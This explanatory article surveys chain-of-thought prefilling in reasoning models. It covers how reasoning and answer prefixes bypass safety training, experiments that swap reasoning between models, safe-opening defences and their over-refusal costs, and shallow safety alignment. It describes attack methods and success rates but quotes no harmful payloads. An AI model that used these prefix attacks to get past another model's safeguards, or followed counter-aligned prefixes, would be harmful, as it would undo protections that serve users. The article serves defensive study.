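# Chain-of-thought prefilling in language models: as an attack and as a training signal

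## How a reasoning model continues text it did not write

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3, is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Like any language model, it generates text by continuing the text before it, even if someone else wrote that text. Prefilling means supplying the first tokens of a model's output, which the model then continues. Software developers use it to control the format of an answer. Attackers use it to get past a model's safety training, because a model whose chain of thought starts working toward a harmful answer tends to give one. Researchers have recently used prefilling in training too, giving the model a bad start and rewarding it only if its final answer is right.

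### Tokens, turns and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write x for the request and y_1, y_2, … for the tokens of the output. At step t the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in this expression records where the earlier tokens came from. In an ordinary run the model sampled them itself a moment before. If a person typed them instead, the calculation goes through in exactly the same way. (A model might still pick up from the wording that a passage is unlike its own, but the procedure does not tell it so.)

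Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like other language models, simply "continue a sequence of tokens". A chat template turns a list of messages into one such sequence, adding control markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Just before generation, the software appends the marker that opens the model's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Templates differ even between models that share a base model, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. Whoever runs the software therefore places the few tokens that separate the user's words from the model's.

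Reasoning models have one more boundary, between the chain of thought and the final answer. In Google Cloud's sample output for one DeepSeek model, a single string contains the reasoning, a closing marker, and then the answer. For other models, the software splits the string at the marker and returns the reasoning in a separate field. Developers train models to produce this layout. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers DeepSeek-R1, reports that the model was rewarded partly for correct answers and partly for following the required format, with its reasoning between the markers.

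### Notation and a harmless example

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, use a notation that will do for everything that follows. Without interference, a reasoning model takes a request x and produces a chain of thought and then an answer. With prefilling there are four pieces:

- x, the request;
- y_pre, the reasoning prefix, which somebody other than the model supplies;
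- y_gen, the rest of the chain of thought, which the model generates;
- y_resp, the final answer, which the model also generates.

The model receives a prompt x and prefilled reasoning y_pre, continues the reasoning with y_gen, and then writes the response y_resp. In the finished output, y_pre and y_gen appear as one continuous chain of thought.

Hugging Face's guide gives a harmless example. The request x asks the model to explain 1+1, and the prefix y_pre is one sentence of reasoning, "The user wants a simple addition." The model continues from there. It might reason that an illustration with two apples would help (y_gen) and then give a short, friendly explanation (y_resp). If x stayed the same but the chain of thought instead opened with the observation that the user is a logic student who wants a derivation from axioms, one would expect a page about successor functions.

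Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the operation at the level of tokens. In normal generation the model samples its first k tokens. In prefilling somebody fixes those k tokens, and the model samples token k+1 conditional on the request and the fixed text. It helps to write out what this does to the probability of a whole output. By the ordinary rules of conditional probability, the chance that the model produces all three pieces unaided is

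P(y_pre | x) × P(y_gen, y_resp | x, y_pre).

Prefilling sets the left-hand factor, the probability of the prefix, to 1 and leaves the right-hand factor unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its reasoning in a particular way once in a thousand runs, and that it gives a particular answer 90% of the time after that opening and 1% of the time otherwise. Without prefilling, the model gives that answer in about 1.1% of runs. With the opening prefilled, it does so in 90%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so the model already had this tendency but rarely showed it because it rarely produced the opening.

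### The two places where a prefix can sit

A reasoning prefix is text placed at the start of the chain of thought, and an answer prefix is text placed at the start of the final answer. The model continues from either one. According to Hugging Face's guide, an answer prefix closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so the model can no longer add to its reasoning, whereas a reasoning prefix leaves the block open.

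After a reasoning prefix, the model can still use y_gen to question the opening, contradict it and change direction. Recovery here means abandoning the direction of a flawed prefix and reaching an appropriate answer. After an answer prefix, any change of direction has to happen in the middle of the reply, where the reader can see it. If someone else writes the entire chain of thought, y_gen is empty and the model goes straight to y_resp, so a reasoning prefix leaves it no more room to recover than an answer prefix would.

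The effect of a reasoning prefix also depends on whether it leads toward or away from the behaviour the developers want. Peng and colleagues call a prefix counter-aligned when it is fluent text that leads away from that behaviour, such as reasoning that starts to comply with a harmful request or reasoning that leads to refusing a harmless one. Its grammar and tone can be ordinary. An aligned prefix leads toward the wanted behaviour.

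### Who can write a prefix, and what for

An open-weight model is one whose parameters can be downloaded. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can prefill it, because they control the entire token sequence. Struppek and colleagues add that these users can also switch off the filters that a company hosting a model can apply to requests and answers, which leaves only the safeguards that the developers trained into the model.

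With a hosted service, the provider assembles the sequence, so a user can insert a prefix only if the provider allows it. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta feature that lets customers supply the opening of the answer and of the chain of thought. Peng and colleagues write that commercial services widely support prefilling the reasoning, but the Anthropic page they cite allowed prefilling only with extended thinking turned off, so users could prefill only the answer. Anthropic's recent models don't accept even answer prefixes and return an error, according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Judging by these pages, prefilling the chain of thought seems to be generally possible with open-weight models but only exceptionally through hosted services.

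Most of the documented reasons for prefilling are routine. A program that needs data in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, can start the answer with an opening brace so that the model writes the data without an introduction. In the example in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the prefix opens a block of Python code, so the model answers a request for a sorting routine with code and no commentary. Anthropic's guide also recommended prefilling for role-play. After fifty turns as Sherlock Holmes, a model may start describing itself as an AI assistant, and a prefix with the character's name in brackets returns it to the role. Prefilling has also been used routinely to start the chain of thought. According to NVIDIA's page for the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, users no longer have to begin the output with the marker that opens the reasoning block, which they needed to do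 with earlier versions to make the model reason at all.

### Training, refusal and how researchers count

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost anything. Developers then train it further, and the part of this work that concerns harm is called safety training. Its most visible result is refusal, in which the model declines a request and may explain why. According to Struppek and colleagues, safety training usually makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely to come next after a harmful request. Too much safety training causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model declines because the reasoning has started from the idea that the question is unsafe.

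Developers have two main methods for this further training. In supervised training, they give the model example outputs and adjust its parameters to make each token of those examples more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, so what it learns is limited by what they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own complete outputs, called rollouts. A scoring rule or another model assigns each rollout a reward, and training makes high-reward rollouts more likely. Developers can use prefilling with either method. They can write an example in which the reasoning starts badly and then corrects itself, or they can supply only the bad start, so that the rewards determine which continuations the model learns.

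Real models go through both supervised training and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, describes four stages. The developers began with supervised training on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Next came supervised training on a broader mix of about 800,000 samples, by the survey's count, many of which were the best of the model's own outputs. A final round of reinforcement learning was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless and to refine its reasoning. The earlier round of reinforcement learning used rewards from fixed rules, such as whether an answer matched the known solution. The final round added rewards from a neural network trained on preferences, because no simple rule can check whether an answer is harmless.

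Two measures of safety come up often. The safety score is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, rates safe. Peng and colleagues compute it on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging the final answer. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under attack. The two don't necessarily add up to 100, as they would if each request got one attempt and the judges used the same standard.

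Struppek and colleagues count an answer as a success for the attacker only if two separate judge models both find that it gives strong, usable help, scoring at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This strict standard lowers the success rate. But they also test 23 kinds of prefix in five variants each, and their broadest measure counts a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts works, which raises the rate, possibly by a lot. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success (real attempts on the same request are surely not independent), at least one of the 115 would succeed about 90% of the time. A success rate from such a study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. To keep the comparison fair, they also send each request 115 times without any prefix.

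### From answer prefixes to reasoning prefixes

The attack is older than reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues trace it to 2023 work by Vega and colleagues, who called it priming and showed that simple answer prefixes could make the open-weight models of the time produce harmful replies. Over the next two years, other groups combined answer prefixes with further techniques or looked for defences, mostly testing only a few models at a time. DeepSeek-R1 was released with open weights in January 2025, so anyone who downloaded it could prefill its chain of thought as well as its answer. Within months, Rager and colleagues (2025) reported that a short, innocuous-looking phrase at the start of the reasoning could be enough to bypass a model's training. Peng and colleagues started from this weakness and used flawed prefixes as training material.

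Prefilling and jailbreaks are often discussed together and have the same aim, but most jailbreaks work only through the user's prompt. The attacker rewrites the request, wraps it in a role-play or a coding exercise, or uses an optimisation procedure to find a string of characters to append. Each of these methods changes x and leaves the model to write every token of its output. In a prefix attack, the attacker leaves x alone, with the harmful request in plain words, and writes the start of the output. In terms of the product above, a prompt jailbreak uses an x that makes a compliant opening probable, while prefilling supplies that opening directly. GCG, the optimisation attack that Peng and colleagues test, searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reasoning with agreement, the kind of opening a prefix attacker would write by hand. It is still a prompt attack because the model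 generates that opening itself. Similarly, text that imitates a chain of thought but sits inside the user's message is part of x, not a reasoning prefix.

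## How far a reasoning prefix changes the answer

Peng and colleagues measured how much the opening of a chain of thought matters by making one model continue reasoning that another had written. For each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, they placed the first 200 words of one model's reasoning at the start of a second model's chain of thought. The second model then continued the reasoning and wrote the answer. The prefixes were whatever the source model happened to write, sometimes safe and sometimes not, and none was composed as an attack.

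### Swapped reasoning on harmful requests

Five of the six models are distilled models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The sixth, Qwen3-4B, dates from July 2025, and its developers used a different dataset and recipe. The number before "B" in each name is the parameter count in billions. The prefixes came from the least safe distilled model, DSQwen-1.5B, and the safest, DSQwen-32B. The table gives safety scores.

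| Model that answers | No prefix | Prefix from DSQwen-1.5B | Prefix from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

DSQwen-32B had the largest drop in safe answers, from 226 out of 313 on its own to 110 when its reasoning began with the smallest model's words.

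Peng and colleagues summarise the table with two averages of relative changes. Prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B lowered the safety scores of the other four distilled models by an average of 36.4%, and prefixes from DSQwen-32B raised the scores of the other four by an average of 91.7%. With prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B, for example, DSQwen-7B fell from 35.94 to 20.77, a loss of 42% of its original score. The other three models lost 22%, 30% and 51%. In percentage points, the average fall across the four was about 21.

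The 91.7% average gain is more misleading, because one model accounts for most of it. DSQwen-1.5B rose from 14.01 to 51.12, a gain of 265%. The other three gained 77%, 23% and 2%, or about 34% on average. Measured in points, the four gains average about 20. In this experiment, good reasoning helped about as much as bad reasoning hurt, although comparing 36.4% with 91.7% makes the benefit look much larger than the harm.

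Two cells of the table work as a rough control, because in them a model continues its own earlier reasoning. If a model's own prefixes go back into it, averaging over them should return the ordinary chance of a safe answer:

Σ P(y_pre | x) × P(safe | x, y_pre) = P(safe | x),

where the sum runs over all the openings the model might write. DSQwen-1.5B moved by 0.7 points in this condition and DSQwen-32B by 2.2. With 313 requests, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so both changes look like noise. So does the 1.6-point gain of DSQwen-14B. The other changes are much larger than that, and it seems safe to say that the content of the prefix caused them, rather than the mere act of inserting text.

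In all ten swaps between different models, the final score lies between the answering model's own score and the source's. DSQwen-1.5B and DSQwen-32B score 58 points apart on their own, and each moved 64% of the way toward the other's score after receiving the other's first 200 words. The share varies a good deal between swaps. Qwen3-4B, for example, moved only 23% of the way toward DSQwen-1.5B's score.

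Qwen3-4B's safety score fell from 95.21 to 84.35 when it received reasoning from DSQwen-32B, the supposedly safer source. This is probably because DSQwen-32B is only the safest of the distilled models, and its own score of 72.20 is far below Qwen3-4B's. The drop is also evidence, as Peng and colleagues argue, that the weakness extends across model families.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B usually does its safety checking in the first 200 words, so replacing them with any foreign text would make its answers somewhat less safe, even if that text were sound. The table has no row in which Qwen3-4B continues its own reasoning on these requests, and none in which it continues the reasoning of a different model that is equally safe. Testing a prefix from a model of another family that also scores about 95 would distinguish the two explanations.

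### Steering toward refusal

Swapping reasoning prefixes also changes how models answer harmless requests. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. Peng and colleagues swapped prefixes between DSQwen-32B, which scored 97.2 for helpfulness on these questions, and the more cautious Qwen3-4B, which scored 84.0. Qwen3-4B rose to 93.2 with DSQwen-32B's reasoning, and DSQwen-32B fell to 88.0 with Qwen3-4B's. If each question is scored as either helped or not helped, DSQwen-32B failed to help on 23 more of the 250 questions. When each model continued its own reasoning, the scores hardly changed (97.2 for DSQwen-32B and 84.8 for Qwen3-4B).

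Peng and colleagues draw attention to the rise, but the fall is at least as interesting for steering. Qwen3-4B is a somewhat cautious model, and its ordinary reasoning passed on much of that caution even though it was not written to cause refusals.

The two experiments also have one pair of models in common. DSQwen-32B's reasoning made Qwen3-4B 11 points less safe on harmful requests and 9 points more helpful on harmless ones. The prefix made Qwen3-4B more willing to comply, which is an improvement on harmless requests but not on harmful ones. This matters for the defences below, which make models less willing.

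### Mathematics, and how much of the solution a prefix contains

For mathematics, Peng and colleagues used the same two sources and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model that answers | No prefix | Prefix from DSQwen-1.5B | Prefix from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 91.2 |
| DSQwen-7B | 85.2 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
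| DSLlama-8B | 81.0 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| DSQwen-14B | 86.4 | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| DSQwen-32B | 89.8 | 82.8 | 92.4 |

Reasoning from the weak source lowered the other four models' scores by 3.6 points on average, while reasoning from the strong source raised the scores of other models in its family by 9.3 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models inherit the quality of the inserted reasoning instead of reassessing it.

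But the gains don't fit the pattern of the safety scores, where a swapped prefix moved a model toward the source and never past it. All four siblings ended up above the 89.8 that DSQwen-32B scored unaided, including a model with a twentieth of its parameters. DSQwen-32B itself gained 2.6 points from its own prefixes, although the identity above implies no gain. The standard error of a score near 90 on 500 problems is about 1.3 points, so chance could explain the 2.6-point gain and perhaps part of the other differences.

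A larger difficulty is that a mathematical prefix can solve part of the problem. A correct choice of method and a few correct lines of algebra leave the model with an easier problem. The model would be right to build on them, so its success doesn't show that it accepts the prefix uncritically.

If the prefixes were again 200 words long, each would be perhaps 270 tokens. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) found that the same 32-billion-parameter distilled model's reasoning averaged 3,101 tokens on 500 problems from the same benchmark. A prefix would then cover less than a tenth of the average reasoning, although it would cover a much larger share on easy problems.

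Even a small fraction of the reasoning can be enough to change the answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested a model on puzzles whose answer is an arithmetic expression, using prefixes cut from the model's own successful reasoning. Late in training, the model solved the puzzle in 62% of runs when the prefix stopped just before the answer's first operator, and in 99.9% when it stopped just after. In a smaller comparison on 29 puzzles, the model succeeded in 0.2% of runs when given only the numbers being used, 1.7% when also given the first operator, and 99.8% when given about 171 tokens of successful reasoning in ordinary language. That reasoning contained the plan for the remaining steps, and screening out particular words did not remove it. Unlike Peng and colleagues' prefixes, these all came from successful runs, so one should expect a smaller effect on MATH500. But the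 results show that a passage can reveal most of a solution without stating the answer.

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tests more directly whether a reasoning prefix supplies the answer or only groundwork for it. One model received part of another's reasoning and either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on a set of logic puzzles, forced answers remained poor until the prefix reached far into the original reasoning. Models that could continue often did better from partial reasoning. Early prefixes on hard problems therefore seldom contain the answer, but they give the receiving model something to build on. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, the receiving models did well without a prefix, so how useful a prefix is depends on the task and on what the receiving model can already do.

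No experiment separates the causes of Peng and colleagues' 9-point gain, but much of it probably comes from work already done in the prefix. The drop with weak prefixes is better evidence that models follow a bad opening, and that drop is fairly small.

The effect may be small partly because 200 words often aren't enough for the reasoning to go irreversibly wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) collected failed attempts by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the 2026 AIME problems, cut each at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples it shows, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, while those from later cuts mostly failed, with a sharp drop in between.

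Misleading reasoning does more damage at the start of a problem than later on. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning at different points in a model's work and counted how often the model recovered. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model recovered in 65.5% of cases when the distraction came at the very start and in 81.5% to 93% when it came later. Three 1.5-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern; the weakest recovered in 44% of cases at the start and 62% to 67% later. Presumably a model recovers more often when it has already done some sound work that it can return to.

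### Safe openings as a defence

If a prefix can make a model more likely to refuse, its operator can insert a cautious prefix before every answer. This requires no training and almost no computation. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* developed the idea in early 2025, mainly on DeepSeek's distilled models and QwQ-32B, another open-weight reasoning model.

In its general form, Thinking Intervention is a program that monitors the chain of thought as it is generated and inserts text when a trigger appears. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". Most of the experiments insert the text at the opening, which makes it a reasoning prefix. For safety, the inserted text is a single first-person sentence describing the model as helpful, respectful and honest. It doesn't mention the request or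 tell the model to refuse.

The safety test used XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. A response counted as correct only if it completely refused a harmful request or fully complied with a harmless one. Without the sentence, the distilled Qwen models complied with nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Adding the sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than 2 points in the two larger models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. It fell more in the 7-billion-parameter model, which fits the idea that a small model has trouble telling a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous.

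Models that were already fairly safe benefited less. QwQ-32B gained about 10 points, and a distilled model with additional safety training gained 3 to 5. The sentence also worked well with safety instructions in the prompt for the 32-billion-parameter model. With the sentence and a prompt that put safety ahead of helpfulness, that model refused about 75% of harmful requests and complied with about 95% of harmless ones.

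The sentence's position and wording both affected refusals. With a safety reminder also in the prompt, the sentence produced about 70% refusals at the start of the reasoning and about 50% in the middle or at the end, while compliance with harmless requests rose slightly, from about 96% to 98%. A longer version, which told the model to check how dangerous the request was, increased correct refusals by roughly another 10 points but reduced compliance with harmless requests by more than 10 points. Changing "I" to "you" made almost no difference. An operator can therefore adjust how cautious the model is by changing the text, but making it more cautious also reduces its compliance with harmless requests.

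Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tests a more explicit opening as a defense against jailbreaks. In the inserted text, the model says it will first check whether the request is safe and refuse at once if it isn't. Yang adds this text to the user's input after a marker that normally opens the reasoning, and relies on the model to treat what follows as its own reasoning. By the definitions used here, this is on the border between a prompt and a reasoning prefix. Because the text goes in the user's input, Yang could also test it on hosted models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, in versions from the first half of 2025.

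Without the safe opening, four published jailbreak methods had success rates of 2.1% to 40.2% against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The opening reduced all four rates to zero. On the hosted models, it reduced attack success to 1.7% or less in every case but one, where success rose from 1.7% to 9.2%. The opening was less reliable on very small models. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reduced one attack's success rate from 90.2% to 11.5% but left another's at 97%.

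These results need some caution. For one of the four attacks, the success rates with reasoning switched on and no defence are identical on AdvBench and a second, quite different benchmark for all four sizes of Qwen3. This is unlikely to be chance, and a copying error seems possible. On the hosted models, a simple request in the prompt for a safe answer did nearly as well as this opening, leaving attack success at 1.7% or less except in one case of 7.5%, so most of the benefit there may not depend on the reasoning. Most importantly, a model that refused everything would score perfectly, because Yang reports no test on harmless requests. The opening's effect on those requests is therefore unknown.

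Yang intervenes in the reasoning on the grounds that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to attack, and later work supports a weaker version of this claim. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving their parameters unchanged. Unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on at every model size, but by only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

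### What the 2026 tests found

In 2026, two research groups tested a safety-focused opening for a model's reasoning and also counted how many harmless requests the model refused. Both took the opening from *SAFEPATH* (2025), a method that usually involves training. Its training-free version starts the reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." *SAFEPATH* reported that this version greatly reduced harmful answers while keeping reasoning accuracy high, and that the sentence worked better at the start of the reasoning than a similar one did at the end.

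*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) used 2,500 harmful requests, chosen from the harder benchmarks, and 2,885 harmless ones. Four classifiers labeled whether each answer was a refusal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used StrongREJECT for harmful requests and XSTest for over-refusal. This Yang is not the one who wrote the jailbreak study. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the rate without the opening and then with it.

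| Test | Model | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Ri and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
| Ri and colleagues | Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
| Ri and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.2 → 24.6 | 13.2 → 38.0 |
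| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled Llama, 8B | 37.3 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 22.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 6.0 |

In every row of the table, the opening reduces harmful answers but increases refusals of harmless requests, often by a lot. On Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, it prevented 15 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and caused 33 additional refusals per hundred harmless ones. The tradeoff was much better for Qwen3-8B in both tests. The opening had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

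Qwen3-8B has a starting rate of 86.9% in one test and 5.8% in the other because the tests differ. Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests and counted compliance, while Yang and colleagues used plainly worded requests and a classifier that judged whether the answer was unsafe. Absolute rates from different studies therefore can't be compared, and a defence that looks nearly perfect on StrongREJECT may fail to prevent most harmful answers to harder requests.

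The losses here are well above the 2 points that the Thinking Intervention experiments found for larger distilled models. Model size is probably part of the explanation. The 2026 tests used no model above 20 billion parameters, and the 2025 experiments had already found larger losses for small models. The wording also differs. A sentence that tells a model to think about safety raises the subject even when the question is about a computer process, whereas a sentence about being helpful and honest does not. Nobody seems to have compared the two sentences on the same requests, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

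Ri and colleagues also tried two defences that insert safety reminders during the reasoning instead of at the start. On Qwen3-8B, the safe opening reduced harmful answers by 18.7 points, one of the later methods reduced them by 6.1, and the other had no effect. The three methods' results were much closer on Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. In a related measurement, after the first 20% of the reasoning, new continuations from the same point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, which may explain why late insertions have less effect.

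The prefix may not need to be a full sentence. Yang and colleagues tried safety-related prefixes of one to eight tokens. On the distilled Llama model, a single token, such as the word "Safety", reduced attack success from 37.4% to 4.5%, while the full eight-token sentence reduced it to 10.5%. On the distilled Qwen model, attack success was 20.1% with one token and 24.6% with eight, with no steady trend in between. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so the shorter prefix may simply have made the models refuse more often, even when a request was harmless.

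The eight-token opening preserves ordinary reasoning, as *SAFEPATH* claims, in some models but not in others. With it, the distilled Llama model fell from 75.2% to 67.4% on MATH500, and the distilled Qwen model lost 12 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-8B improved on both tests. Its score on AIME also rose, from 40.0% to 53.3%, but the test had 30 problems, so the difference is only four problems. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) makes a similar claim for a method that steers only the early steps, in models that reason about images as well as text. It reports that the steered models were as accurate as the undefended ones on mathematical problems with pictures.

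Both tests used only models from 2025, so they do not show how prefixes affect newer ones. A safe opening also protects a model only if its operator wants the protection. A company that hosts a model can add an opening that users cannot remove, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out or replace it with a counter-aligned prefix. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* notes this problem and advises providers to weigh the security risk before they let the public edit a model's reasoning.

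## Why models follow a reasoning prefix

A model trained only to predict text can be expected to continue a prefix. But most of the models in the swap experiments had also been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they refused a good share of them when they wrote their own reasoning. Researchers have proposed four reasons why this training fails when the model doesn't write the opening itself: safety training changes only the first tokens of an answer, later reasoning draws more on earlier reasoning than on the prompt, some prefixes end where only one continuation is likely, and models get little practice at recovering from a bad opening. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

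### Safety training that changes only the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models with their base models, the versions that existed before instruction and safety training. The models were Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then gave the chat model and the base model the same request and the same harmful answer, and at each position k they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

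D_k = Σ P_chat(v | x, y_<k) × ln [P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)],

where y_<k is the answer before position k and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly.

A small example with invented numbers shows how it behaves. Suppose every possible next token falls into one of three groups.

| Next token | Base, position 1 | Chat, position 1 | Base, position 20 | Chat, position 20 |
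|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gives or continues the harmful answer | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Anything else | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At position 1 the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.35), or about 2.67. At position 20 it is 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90), or about 0.013, roughly 200 times smaller. Once twenty tokens of a harmful answer are in place, this chat model behaves almost like its base model.

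Qi and colleagues found this general pattern in both pairs of real models. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment. As they prefilled more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Prefilling a refusal has the reverse effect, even in base models, which have had no safety training. Without a prefix, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With one of five short refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had been trained on enough text to continue a refusal in the usual way. Safety training can therefore succeed easily by making refusal openings very likely and changing nothing else. Consistent with this, the chat models began about 96%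 of their answers to these requests with one or two stock phrases.

Divergence alone doesn't show that a model is vulnerable, so behavioural tests are also needed. In the example above, the chat model has only a 3% chance of switching to a refusal at position 20. If it had the same chance at each of 20 successive tokens, it would switch in 46% of runs, compared with 18% for the base model, so small differences per token can add up. The divergence also reflects every other difference between the base and chat models, including the effects of ordinary training in following instructions.

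Shallow safety training can only partly explain why models follow reasoning prefixes. It explains why they follow unsafe prefixes on harmful requests, but not why swapped prefixes lowered scores in mathematics, where there is nothing to refuse. Base models also readily continue a refusal, which suggests a more general cause. A chain of thought seldom opens with a stock refusal phrase, so safety training probably does not work through such phrases in reasoning models.

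### Incomplete learning further into the answer

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, ask why safety training would stop at the first tokens. Training minimises a loss that has one term per token,

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

and changes the model's parameters according to the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Bach and colleagues argue that the early terms produce stronger gradients, because early tokens depend on a shorter context and influence every later prediction. Later positions then receive too weak a signal to change fully. On Llama 3.1 8B they measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones.

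In their main text, they base their argument for the weakening on the form of the loss and report no measured gradients. The base-model results suggest a simpler cause. If a base model already continues a refusal opening safely, the later tokens of a refusal add little to the loss, and there is little left to learn from them. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients, though in the opposite situation, when they trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model's predictions were furthest from the examples. This fits the ordinary view that gradients are large wherever a model's predictions are badly wrong. Six training steps raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

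The more persuasive evidence from Bach and colleagues is an experiment on tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and common words. During generation, they lowered each such token's score in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of a four-token answer prefix from 47.5% to 0.2%. The procedure amplifies the difference that safety training made, so it could not have worked if the training had left no trace at later positions. The training seems to affect later parts of the answer too, but too weakly to matter.

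This result has two limitations. Scores on the accompanying general benchmarks stayed mostly stable, but those benchmarks don't count refusals of harmless requests. The analysis of which tokens the base model favours compared the Llama 3 chat model with the Llama 3.1 base model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

### Attention to earlier reasoning

To produce each new token, a language model combines information from all earlier tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. This mechanism is called attention, and an attention map shows the weights as a grid. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses attention maps to argue that later reasoning draws mostly on earlier reasoning and much less on the prompt. If so, a sentence would have more influence inside the chain of thought than in the user's message.

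The maps come from a single request to the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and show only its final layer. In one run, the prompt included a statement that the model was a safe assistant. This statement received little weight in the later reasoning, and the model answered a question about making an incendiary weapon. In the other run, nearly the same statement came at the start of the reasoning. It received considerably more weight, and the model refused.

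However, the chain of thought that led to the refusal was only a few sentences long, while the other ran to many paragraphs. Because attention weights add up to 1, a sentence gets a larger share when there is less other text. The higher attention could just as easily be a result of the refusal as its cause.

Attention maps would not settle the question, even with many more examples. An attention weight shows how much a token contributes at one step in one layer, but not what information is passed along. Information from the prompt can also arrive indirectly, through reasoning tokens that attended to the prompt in earlier layers. A better test would block attention from the later reasoning to the prefix and check whether the answer changes.

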